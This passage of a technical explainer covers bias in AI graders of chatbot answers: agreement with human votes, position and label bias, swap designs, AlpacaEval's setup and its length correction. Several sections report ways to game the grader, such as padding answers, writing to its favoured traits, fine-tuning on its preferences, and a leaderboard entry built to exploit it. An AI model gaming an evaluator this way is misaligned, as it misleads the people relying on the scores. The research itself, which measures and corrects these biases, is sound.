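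Matching the agreement between two people is also a lower standard than it may seem. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, or 33%. If GPT-4 chooses A, it agrees with two of the three voters, or 67%, although it has done no better than the two people who chose A. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gives a related warning about comparing a grader's agreement with a majority vote to the agreement between individuals, since a majority vote reduces the effect of individual quirks.

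Zheng and colleagues therefore also calculated the highest score possible, which a grader would get by always giving the verdict that most voters gave. On the opening questions, this maximum was 81% with ties counted and 90% with ties dropped. GPT-4 scored 15 points below the maximum with ties counted and 5 points below it with ties dropped.

Two details of the voting may have affected these figures. People were told to use the tie button sparingly, but GPT-4 was not. When someone disagreed with GPT-4, the website also showed them its judgment and let them change their vote. People called the judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better. But counting the revised votes would have raised the agreement figures, and the paper does not say whether the researchers did so.

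### How dropping ties hides a weak grader

The average agreement also depends on which models the grader compares. With ties dropped, GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time on closely matched models and nearly 100% on the most unequal ones. Including a weak model such as LLaMA-13B therefore raises a grader's average, although a benchmark is most useful for distinguishing models of similar quality.

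Dropping ties can make a poor grader look almost as good as a strong one. The team also took 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two unnamed chatbots the same question and vote for the better answer.

| Grader | Agreement, ties counted | Agreement, ties dropped | Comparisons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 48% |

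GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 in agreement with human votes was 10 points with ties counted but 4 with ties dropped. GPT-3.5's verdicts reversed more often when the answers were swapped, and each reversal counted as a tie, so dropping ties removed it. The remaining comparisons were those where its verdict stayed the same, which tend to be the easy ones. Any figure for agreement without ties therefore needs to be reported with the share of comparisons that remain.

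Dropping ties also raises agreement on MT-Bench when GPT-4 grades each answer separately. When the researchers turned these scores into winners and ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time with ties dropped, the same as for pairwise comparison. With ties counted, agreement was 60%, lower than the 66% for pairwise comparison, partly because two separate scores are often equal.

### Later graders and human votes

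Later models have not done much better than GPT-4 on this measure. Soumik gave 400 of the MT-Bench comparisons to five graders from 2024 and 2025 and included ties. With a plain prompt and a single answer order, agreement with the human votes ranged from 58.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 66.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best result was 71.0%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detailed scoring guide, step-by-step reasoning and both orders.

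Ties account for part of the gap. People called 24% of these comparisons ties, but with the plain prompt four of the five graders called only 3% or 4% ties. Those four could therefore have agreed with people on at most 80% of the comparisons.

Agreement with people also depends heavily on the task. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority preference of three experts on 75.3% of 100 samples. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human votes on advertising in chatbot answers, again with ties allowed, and the best of eight recent graders matched them only about half the time. One of the eight, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had almost always picked the correct answer in JudgeBench, so recognising correct answers is evidently not enough to predict what people will like. Pooling the eight graders' votes did not close the gap either. After training on human preferences,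 Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did better than the pool.

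## What swapping positions and labels cancels, and what it leaves

The Vicuna and MT-Bench researchers dealt with position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders. Swapping can remove a bonus for coming first or for being labeled A, but it leaves any preference for the text itself, whether that comes from quality or style.

### The margin model

The model that explained the Vicuna conflicts had two terms: d, the lead in quality that answer X has over answer Y, and b, the bonus for whichever answer comes first. Call the number of points by which the grader favours X its margin, so that X wins if the margin is positive. Two more terms can affect it:

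- l, the bonus for carrying the letter A, which counts for X when X is A and against X when X is B
- s, the grader's preference for the source or style of X's text over Y's

The margin is then:

margin = d ± b ± l + s

This is a simplification, because real graders are partly random and their biases vary from question to question. On MT-Bench, for example, order mattered much more in the humanities than in mathematics.

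The position term is older than language models. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a version that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977, which also suits home advantage in sport. If π is a team's strength and γ is the advantage of playing at home, team i beats visiting team j with probability:

p = γπ_i / (γπ_i + π_j)

The log-odds of a win, ln(p / (1 − p)), are then ln π_i − ln π_j + ln γ. This has the same form as d + b.

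### Two prompts or four

Suppose that X is better by 1 point, that coming first is worth 2 points and the letter A 1.5, and that the grader has no preference for either style. There are four ways to arrange the prompt:

| | X first | X second |
|---|---|---|
| X labelled A | 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
| X labelled B | 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2.5 |

In the usual swap test, the first answer is always labeled Assistant A. X is therefore first and labeled A in one prompt, where its margin is 4.5, and second and labeled B in the other, where its margin is −2.5. The average of the two margins is 1, the true difference in quality, so both bonuses cancel. Half the difference between the margins is 3.5, which is b + l, but a grader with a position bonus of 3.5 and no letter bonus would produce the same two margins. The usual swap therefore removes both biases but doesn't show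 which one the grader has.

The result changes if each model keeps its letter when its answer moves. Suppose X is Assistant B in both prompts. The margins are then 1.5 and −2.5, which average −0.5, so Y wins although X is better. The position bonus cancels, but the letter bonus remains. A program that gives each model a fixed letter and then shuffles the order would make this mistake on every question.

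Separating position bias from letter bias takes all four prompts. The margin averages 3 when X is first and −1 when X is second, so the position bonus is half the difference, or 2. It averages 2.5 when X is A and −0.5 when X is B, so the letter bonus is 1.5. The four prompts also test whether the bonuses are additive. If they are, changing X's letter from A to B should lower the margin by the same amount in either position, here 3 points. The renaming test on MT-Bench covered all four arrangements if the renaming swapped the two letters.

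Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, used such rearrangements to correct a grader's verdicts. They recorded the probability that the grader would answer "A" in three prompts:

1. the default prompt, with X first as A and Y second as B
2. the same answers with the same letters, but with Y printed first
3. Y first as A and X second as B, as in the usual swap

An unbiased grader would give "A" the same probability in the first two prompts, where A is the same text. Its probabilities for "A" in the first and third prompts would add up to 100%, because A is the other text in the third. Without needing human verdicts, the method fits a curve that converts the raw probabilities into corrected ones that meet both conditions as closely as possible. The curve never turns a higher raw probability into a lower corrected one, and an extra term discourages the useless solution of 50% for every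 pair.

On RewardBench, the correction raised the agreement (kappa) between GPT-3.5's verdicts on rearranged prompts from 0.20 to 0.32, but raised its accuracy only from 65.3% to 67.1%. GPT-4o's verdicts needed much less correction, and its average kappa across three benchmarks rose from 0.781 to 0.785.

The researchers also tried each condition separately. For GPT-3.5, the condition on the first two prompts raised kappa to 0.274, and the condition on the first and third raised it to 0.268. They took a larger gain from the first condition as a sign of position bias, and a larger gain from the second as a sign of letter bias. Both conditions help, but the gains differ by only 0.006, and the third prompt changes each answer's position as well as its letter, so these results don't establish which bias is larger.

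Research on multiple-choice questions suggests that neutral labels can make position bias worse. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models favoured the answer labelled A, possibly because "A" often begins an English sentence. When "I" was one of the labels, small models favoured that instead. With letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, the letter bias shrank somewhat but the position bias grew substantially. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) replaced the letters with rare symbols, and the models' overall bias changed unpredictably. If graders behave the same way, b and l are not independent, and removing a favoured letter may increase the effect of position.

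With more than two options, one swap is not enough. *Lost in the Logic* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer each five-option logic question five times, with the correct answer under a different letter each time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) does the same for graders that choose a score from a printed list, putting each score in each position equally often.

### The preference that stays with the text

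Now suppose the grader gives Y an extra 1.5 points for style, so s is −1.5. All four margins in the table fall by 1.5, and their average becomes −0.5. Y wins even though the test is perfectly balanced and X's answer is better. Style stays with the text, just as quality does, so swapping positions and labels cannot separate the two. The same is true of any preference the grader may have for its own writing.

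An experimenter can, however, move a printed source name from one text to another. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) did this with pairs of items that came from different websites and met a user's requirements equally well. Each item appeared with each website's name in each position, which again takes four prompts. This isolates the effect of the name, but each text keeps its own style.

Collecting more verdicts does not help either, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved. Let θ be an answer's quality, let x be 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and let c be the bonus that the grader gives for elaboration. The verdicts depend only on the total, θ + cx. For any number δ, the total stays the same if:

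- θ becomes θ + δx
- c becomes c − δ

An elaborate answer with a quality of 3 and a style bonus of 1 is therefore indistinguishable from one with a quality of 4 and no bonus. The researchers checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from real graders. Every value of c fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Position bias can be separated from quality because the same answer can appear in both positions.

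A statistical program will still estimate c, but the estimate depends on an assumption, typically that elaborate answers are no better on average than terse ones. If elaborate answers are better, the correction removes some of the real difference in quality.

Xu and colleagues found two ways around this. One is to write a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, so that style changes but quality doesn't. The other is to get trusted quality ratings for a few answers, at least ten in their tests, and apply the correction only if it brings the grader closer to those ratings. This may be worth the effort mainly for cheap graders. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, always chose the more elaborate of two answers with the same content. For five biased but otherwise competent graders, the share of the five best answers they identified rose by 20 to 32 percentage points with the correction, but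 the strongest graders did not improve.

### Three rules for handling order

Researchers commonly handle answer order in one of three ways. They can have the grader score both answers in both orders and average the scores. They can collect a verdict in each order and count any disagreement as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. Or they can have it grade each pair once, in random order.

Suppose models X and Y answer the same 100 questions, and X's answer is better on 70. On 60 questions the difference is clear and the grader always picks the better answer, so X wins 45 and Y wins 15. On the other 40 the answers are close. X's answer is better on 25 of these, but the position bonus outweighs the difference, so the answer shown first always wins. This split between clear and close pairs is realistic, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts conflicted mostly when its scores were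 close.

| Method | X's wins on clear pairs | X's wins on close pairs | X's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 45 | 40 | 85% |
| X always second | 45 | 0 | 45% |
| Random order | 45 | about 20 | about 65% |
| Both orders, ties count as half a win | 45 | 20 (from 40 ties) | 65% |
| Both orders, ties dropped | 45 of 60 | none left | 75% |
| Both orders, exact scores averaged | 45 | 25 | 70% |

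Random order and the tie rule both remove the unfair advantage, which was worth 40 percentage points. But they give X 65% instead of the 70% it deserves, because they split the close pairs evenly when X should have won 25 of the 40. In general, if position decides a share c of the pairs and X wins a share w of the rest, X's score is:

score = (1 − c)w + c/2

Here the score is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.65. The more pairs position decides, the closer the score gets to 50%. Dropping ties exaggerates X's lead in this example.

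Averaging exact scores across the two orders recovers the real difference d, however small, because the bias b is added to it in one order and subtracted from it in the other. But graders usually give whole numbers, so a small difference can be lost. If X gets 8 and Y gets 7 in one order, and the scores are reversed in the other, the average is a tie.

*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) used the tie rule to study which personal qualities models would choose to improve in themselves. Nearly half of the definite choices made by two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, reversed when the order was swapped. According to the paper, such reversals move a score towards 50% but do not create a false winner. This is true of a single pair, where a reversal produces a tie, but the overall winner can still be wrong if clear and close pairs favour different sides. Suppose X wins only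 25 of 60 clear pairs but is slightly better in 38 of 40 close ones. If the close pairs all end in ties, X scores 45% despite being better in 63 of the 100 pairs.

Averaging probabilities also pulls results towards 50%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, studied a grader's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its preference responds to a difference in quality. Let D be the share of equally good pairs on which the grader picks the first answer, minus the share on which it picks the second. If researchers average its probabilities over both orders, its apparent sensitivity to small differences is:

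apparent sensitivity ≈ true sensitivity × (1 − D²)

A grader that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its sensitivity appears to be only 36% of the true value. If it would prefer one answer 62% of the time without position bias, it chooses that answer about 94% of the time when the answer is first and 15% when it is second. The average is 55%, so the better answer still comes out ahead, but its lead looks much smaller.

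Liu and colleagues found that averaging both orders left Llama-4-Scout's apparent sensitivity to quality at 54% of the value they estimated when they accounted for position. This gap matters when researchers combine several graders and give less weight to those that seem insensitive. Liu and colleagues recommend including a position term for each grader in the statistical model. On MT-Bench, adding these terms moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude-v1 into first place, where human votes also ranked it.

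### Alternating labels and assigning them at random

Alternating labels means calling system X Assistant A on the first question, Assistant B on the second, and so on. It is most useful when one prompt contains many questions. If a grader reads twenty pairs in a row, X is always Assistant A, and A gives the better answer to the first few questions, the grader may then favour A on the next close one. Alternating the labels prevents this because A no longer refers to the same system throughout. It does not stop a grader from recognising a system by its style from one question to the next.

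If each pair goes into a separate request, the grader doesn't receive the earlier pairs. Alternating the labels then only splits the letter bonus between the two models, and the position bonus too if the first answer is always A.

Alternating the letters corrects the totals but not the individual verdicts. Over an even number of questions, X and Y are labeled A equally often, so neither has an overall advantage. But if the letter A adds 1.5 points to each verdict and there is no other bias, an answer that is better by 1 point still loses whenever its rival is labeled A. Finding out which answer to a particular question was better requires grading that pair twice, with the letters swapped the second time.

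Strict alternation can also coincide with a pattern in the questions. If a researcher listed each MT-Bench question with its follow-up and alternated the labels, X would be labeled A on every opening question and B on every follow-up. A difference between X's results on the two kinds of question could then come from the labels. A grader that reads many pairs in one prompt might also detect the alternation. Assigning labels at random avoids both problems.

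For a short list without such patterns, alternation has the advantage of exact balance. Coin flips have an 11% chance of making one system A on at least eight of ten questions. A good compromise is to shuffle a list with equal numbers of As and Bs. In the example with 100 questions, choosing the order by coin flip would give X's score a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points around 65%. Putting X first on exactly 50 randomly chosen questions would reduce it to 2.5.

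Studies with GPT graders have used random assignment and full swaps:

- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, with a random order each time. With so many repeats, both orders come up often for every question, so this also largely balances the results for single questions.
- AlpacaEval, a leaderboard graded by GPT-4, randomises the order by default, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.
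- *MallowsPO* (2024), a paper on training models from preferences, had GPT-4 grade every pair in both orders.

None of these three used strict alternation, so the case for it rests on the reasoning above rather than on a measured comparison. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) labels the answers "Answer 1", "Answer 2" and so on, and draws a new random order for each grader instead of using a single one, so that the same answer does not come first for all of them.

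### What probabilities add to verdicts

A verdict alone shows which answer the grader preferred but not by how much. Many models can also output the probability of each possible verdict. Suppose the grader gives X a 95% chance of being better when X comes first and 30% when X comes second. The verdicts conflict, so the tie rule gives each answer half a win, but the average of the two probabilities is 62.5%, which favours X.

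Averaging a weak grader's probabilities across both orders, instead of combining its two final verdicts, can make a large difference. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama-3.1-8B choose between "better", "equal" and "worse" in both orders. When they combined its two verdicts, its accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7%, with half a point for each tie. When they averaged the probabilities first and then took the most likely verdict, accuracy rose to 73.1%. The two methods differ only on pairs where the verdicts conflict, so the probabilities for those pairs still contained useful information about which answer was better. GPT-4o, whose verdicts were far more consistent, gained at most 1 percentage point from averaging probabilities.

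Asking a grader to explain first narrows the spread of its verdicts, as it does with scores. When GPT-4o chose between two options on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. After an explanation, the probabilities therefore added little to the verdict itself.

Probabilities can also undo the pull towards 50%. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) showed that averaging the log-odds of the two orders cancels a constant position bias exactly. In the earlier example, the better answer had a 94% chance in first place and 15% in second. The log-odds are 2.7 and −1.7, and their average is 0.5, which converts back to the original 62%. But log-odds change rapidly near 0% and 100%. They are 6.9 for a probability of 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%, so a tiny change in a confident verdict can outweigh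 everything else.

If only verdicts are available, researchers can still estimate the bias from many swapped pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated comparisons with one unbiased grader and one that favoured the first answer. Using verdicts from both orders, their method estimated a position bias of 0.01 for the first grader and 1.40 for the second, consistent with how they had built them. Using verdicts from only one order, the estimates remained clearly wrong, because a preference for the first answer could equally mean that the first answers were better.

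### The price of the second call

Grading both orders doubles the number of requests, and grading all four arrangements quadruples it. *JudgeLM* (2023) argues that judging twice is a compromise that doubles the time and leaves the grader as biased as before. It proposes training the grader on extra copies of its training examples with the answers swapped, so that the grader learns to ignore position, but this is possible only with a model that one can train.

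Whether the second call is worth its price depends on what is scarce. Suppose the questions in the 100-question example are a random sample from a much larger set, and the budget covers 100 calls:

| Use of the calls | Calls | Standard error of X's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one random order each | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 50 questions, both orders | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 questions, both orders | 200 | 3.6 points |

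If there are plenty of questions, using a grading call on a new question is slightly better than using it to grade the same pair with the answers swapped. If the set is fixed, as with the 80 Vicuna questions, grading each pair in both orders makes the score more precise. It also identifies the pairs whose verdicts conflict, which grading in a single random order cannot do.

Another option is to estimate the position bias and subtract it. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) describes both averaging two calls per pair and making a single call and fitting a "home advantage" for the favoured position. *CalibraEval* needs three prompts per pair to fit its curve, but only for a sample of the pairs. With GPT-3.5, a 10% sample gave over 85% of the full improvement. That averages 1.2 calls per pair, with three for each sampled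 pair and one for each of the others.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) worked out in *DIAL* when position bias can be estimated without showing any pair in both orders. Suppose the grader compares three models, with X shown before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. The three margins add up to three times the position bonus, because X's lead in quality over Y, Y's over Z and Z's over X must sum to zero. This assumes that each model has one overall level of quality, so in practice it takes many questions.

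Such estimates can be imprecise. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted terms for quality, position, length and model family to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench. In their data, Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and LLaMA-13B the other way round, so a position bias would have distorted the ranking. They estimated a slight bias towards the second answer, but the 95% interval (−0.253 to +0.076) included zero. In the swap tests on MT-Bench, GPT-4 had favoured the first answer. A fitted term of this kind also subtracts the same bonus from every pair. Averaging the scores from both orders cancels each pair's own bonus, so it is safer when the bias varies between subjects.

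## AlpacaEval: anonymous identifiers and random order in a public leaderboard

AlpacaEval is a public chatbot leaderboard that Stanford researchers launched in May 2023, with GPT-4 as the grader. It shows the grader each pair of answers once, in random order, and relies on the number of questions to even out the effect of position.

### From AlpacaFarm to a leaderboard

The leaderboard grew out of AlpacaFarm, a simulator for research on training models with human preferences. Collecting preferences from people is slow and expensive, so in *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced crowd workers with OpenAI models. Their pool of 13 simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. It cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons instead of $300. The simulated annotators tended to favour the first answer and answers from their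 own model. The researchers randomised the order to correct for the bias towards the first answer.

They also assembled 805 test instructions from five existing sets, including the 80 Vicuna questions. To see whether these resembled real use, they compared the win rates of 11 systems on these instructions with their win rates on 200 requests that people had typed into a demo of the chatbot Alpaca. The two sets of win rates were closely related (R² = 0.97), although most of the demo requests were simple.

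AlpacaEval uses nearly the same 805 instructions. A new model answers all of them, and the grader compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The new model's score is its win rate against the baseline. Adding a model therefore takes 805 gradings, however many models are already on the leaderboard.

The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the baseline. The *AlpacaEval* documentation (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 beat this baseline 95.3% of the time and ChatGPT 86.1%, which left little room for better models to score higher. AlpacaEval 2.0, released in January 2024, used GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, as both the baseline and the grader.

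### "m", "M" and one random order

*Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025) reproduces the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompt. The prompt tells the grader that it is helping to build a leaderboard of language models. The grader reads the instruction and two "unordered outputs", identified only as "m" and "M". It must choose the output that is best "from a human perspective" and reply with only that output's identifier.

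The program then reads the probabilities that the grader assigned to the two letters. If p_i is the probability that the new model's answer to instruction i is better, the score is:

win rate = 100 × (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_805) / 805

A narrow preference thus counts for less than a confident one. If the two answers are identical, each model gets half a win.

Each identifier marks a position in the prompt. In a version of the prompt printed in *ELSPR* (2025), the first output is labelled "m". Because the order is random, "m" is sometimes the baseline and sometimes the new model, so any bonus for coming first or for the lower-case letter cancels out on average over many instructions.

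AlpacaEval also uses the instruction to seed the random order, so every new model appears first on the same instructions. Across 805 instructions, a model will usually appear first between 46.5% and 53.5% of the time. If appearing first raised its win rate by 20 points, an imbalance at the edge of that range would shift its score by only 0.7 points. The shift would be similar for every model, so it would hardly affect the ranking.

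Verdicts on single instructions are much less reliable. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo grade AlpacaEval answers in both orders. Across the three pairings of three closely matched models, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the same answer in both orders on only 59–62% of the instructions. Asking it to explain its reasoning first raised this to 70–72%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, order changed at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of the instructions.

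The prompt contains no model names, so a famous name cannot affect the grade, but an answer's length, style and any resemblance to the grader's own writing can still affect it.

### How the graders compared with people

The AlpacaEval team tested graders on about 650 instructions. For each instruction, four crowd workers had chosen the better of two answers. The table shows some of the results from the *AlpacaEval* documentation.

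| Grader | Agreement with people | Cost per 1,000 comparisons | Bias | Variance | Chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval prompt | 69.2% | $13.60 | 28.4 | 14.6 | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.1% | $5.50 | 30.2 | 15.6 | 65% |
| One person | 65.7% | $300.00 | 0 | 34.3 | 64% |
| Claude | 65.3% | $3.30 | 32.4 | 18.5 | 66% |
| GPT-4, Vicuna prompt | 65.3% | $13.90 | 31.6 | 15.9 | 74% |
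| Always the longer answer | 62.2% | $0 | 37.8 | 0 | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | $0.80 | 39.4 | 34.1 | 59% |

Agreement is the chance that a grader's choice matches the majority of three people. The human figure comes from comparing each person with the other three, so agreement is measured the same way for people and models.

The AlpacaEval team had each grader judge every pair of answers four times. "Bias" here means the percentage of pairs on which a grader's most common verdict differed from the most common human verdict, so it is zero for people by definition. Variance is the percentage of single verdicts that differed from the majority of the grader's other three. The team set GPT-4's randomness to zero but still varied the order of the answers, so order probably caused much of its variance.

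GPT-4 matched the majority slightly more often than a single person did, because its verdicts varied less. But a rule that always chose the longer answer agreed with people 62.2% of the time, only 7 points less than GPT-4 and 5 points more than ChatGPT. Some of GPT-4's agreement may therefore come from preferring longer answers, as the crowd workers did. The team suspected that the workers' preference came from how the judgments had been collected, and found that the workers often favoured style over factual accuracy.

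These figures are for the first version of AlpacaEval. Another row in the documentation seems to describe the version 2.0 grader under the wrong name. It lists 65.7% agreement, the same as for one person, at a cost of $4.30.

### Correcting for length

People may prefer longer answers too, but a leaderboard gives developers a reason to exploit the preference. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that this was easy to do by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The last column shows the win rates after their correction for length.

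| Model | Instructed to be | Win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | (standard) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Concise | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | (standard) | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Detailed | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | Concise | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | (standard) | 15.7% | 25.3% |
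| Claude 2.1 | Detailed | 24.4% | 30.3% |

The correction estimates what the win rate would have been if the two answers had been equally long. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the grader's preference between model m and baseline b on instruction x:

log-odds of a win = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh(ΔL / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x

The terms have the following meanings:

- θ is a model's general strength.
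- ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of these differences.
- φ is the effect of length on the grader's preference. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer adds little.
- γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ allows this difficulty to affect models differently.

To compute the length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval sets ΔL to zero, which removes the middle (length) term, and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions. Suppose the other two terms add up to −0.4 and the length term adds 0.76. The log-odds are then 0.36, which is a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4, which is a 40% chance, so the model wins mainly because its answer is longer.

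The correction helped models with short answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Several open models with long answers fell 8 places, as one would expect if their developers had exploited the grader's preference for length.

The corrected ranking was also closer to that of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The p-value for the difference was 0.07, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not conclusive.

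Length still has some effect after the correction. Claude 2.1, when told to be detailed, still matched GPT-4 with standard instructions. The regression also doesn't separate padding from useful detail, the same problem that *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* identified with corrections for elaborate answers. The corrected scores agree more closely with Chatbot Arena, which is some reassurance, although Arena voters may also respond to surface features.

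### A baseline written by the grader

In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares every new answer with one of its own. If it favours its own writing, every other model's win rate will be too low. The ranking could still be right if this bias lowers all the win rates by about the same amount, but it might lower them less for models that write like GPT-4 Turbo. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* warns that graders may favour models trained on their outputs.

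Dubois and colleagues checked whether using other graders would change the ranking. They kept GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline, so that model always scores 50%. Each row of the table shows one grader's win rates for the other four models.

| Grader | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
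| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three graders ranked the models in the same order, and neither Claude nor Mistral placed itself above GPT-4 Turbo. But their scores differed widely. Claude scored itself 2.9 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did and scored every other model lower. Mistral scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it also scored the others higher. These differences could reflect some self-preference or different grading standards. Five models are also too few to show that graders would agree on the order of closely matched models.

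The choice of baseline can affect the ranking even without self-preference. A single baseline works well only if preferences are transitive, meaning that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X also beats Z, and by a predictable margin. Xu and colleagues found that this is only roughly true. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each beat the other 50% of the time, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. With perfect transitivity, GPT-4 Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but its win rate was 72%.

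Small differences like this can change the order of closely matched models. The researchers ranked 20 models using each one in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. When they graded each pair once in random order, they found a cycle in the overall results, in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. No such cycle appeared when they graded every pair twice in each order.

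"Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge" recommends comparing every model with every other and fitting one strength score per model to the results. With length control, this raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964 on the paper's set of models. A variant that needs fewer comparisons matches each new model with only a few opponents of similar strength and does almost as well.

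### Writing to the grader's taste

A grader may also favor traits other than length. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) scored pairs of answers on 29 traits, such as friendliness, clarity and freedom from severe errors. They used a regression to estimate how much each trait influenced a grader's choices in different kinds of conversation. Then they told models to show the three traits the grader favored most, or the three it favored least, and measured the models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

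| Model answering | Traits requested | Graded by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Graded by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Most liked | 81.94% | 50.76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Least liked | 52.04% | 22.08% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 13.66% | 9.18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Most liked | 42.49% | 11.94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Least liked | 12.97% | 6.06% |

The paper's headline figure, a change of up to 31.94 points, comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo's grading of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. With the leaderboard's actual grader, GPT-4 Turbo, instructing the same model to show the grader's preferred traits raised its score by only 0.76 points. The largest gain with this grader among the four models instructed this way was 2.76 points. Asking for the least preferred traits had a much larger effect, lowering GPT-4 Turbo's score by 27.92 points.

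One reason may be that GPT-4 Turbo gave more weight to correctness, which a model cannot achieve just by being asked for it. In the regression, an answer with fewer severe errors but otherwise equal traits had a 76% chance of winning when GPT-4 Turbo judged, compared with 63% when people did. The fall of 27.92 points may also partly reflect worse answers. When two of the researchers judged answers to 80 of the questions themselves, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate stayed at 50% when it was asked for the most-liked traits and fell to 35% when it was asked for the least-liked ones.

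Training a model to suit the grader had a similar effect. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on the preferences they had estimated for each grader. Its win rate rose from 6.52% to 17.34% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the grader, but only from 3.08% to 4.10% with GPT-4 Turbo.

### The leaderboard today

AlpacaEval is no longer a guide to the best models. A copy of the project's repository records on Ecosyste.ms shows a last update on December 27, 2024. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* gives the same date for the leaderboard and reports that, as of October 2026, it included no leading models from 2025 or 2026. Small software updates since then include an option to use GPT-4.1 as the grader, but scores from a different grader can't be compared with those on the leaderboard.

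The highest length-controlled score belongs to an entry built to show that the benchmark can be gamed. The project advises against using AlpacaEval in place of human evaluation for important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

EvalScope, a toolkit for evaluating models, also offers AlpacaEval, with a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023 as the default grader. The toolkit reports the raw win rate but not the length-corrected one.

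## Graders that recognise their own writing without being told the source

AlpacaEval's prompt contains no model names, but a grader may recognise its own answer from the writing alone. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 can do this and whether it leads them to favour their own work. They tentatively concluded that both are true. Other researchers have since argued that much of the apparent favouritism has other causes.

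### News summaries without names

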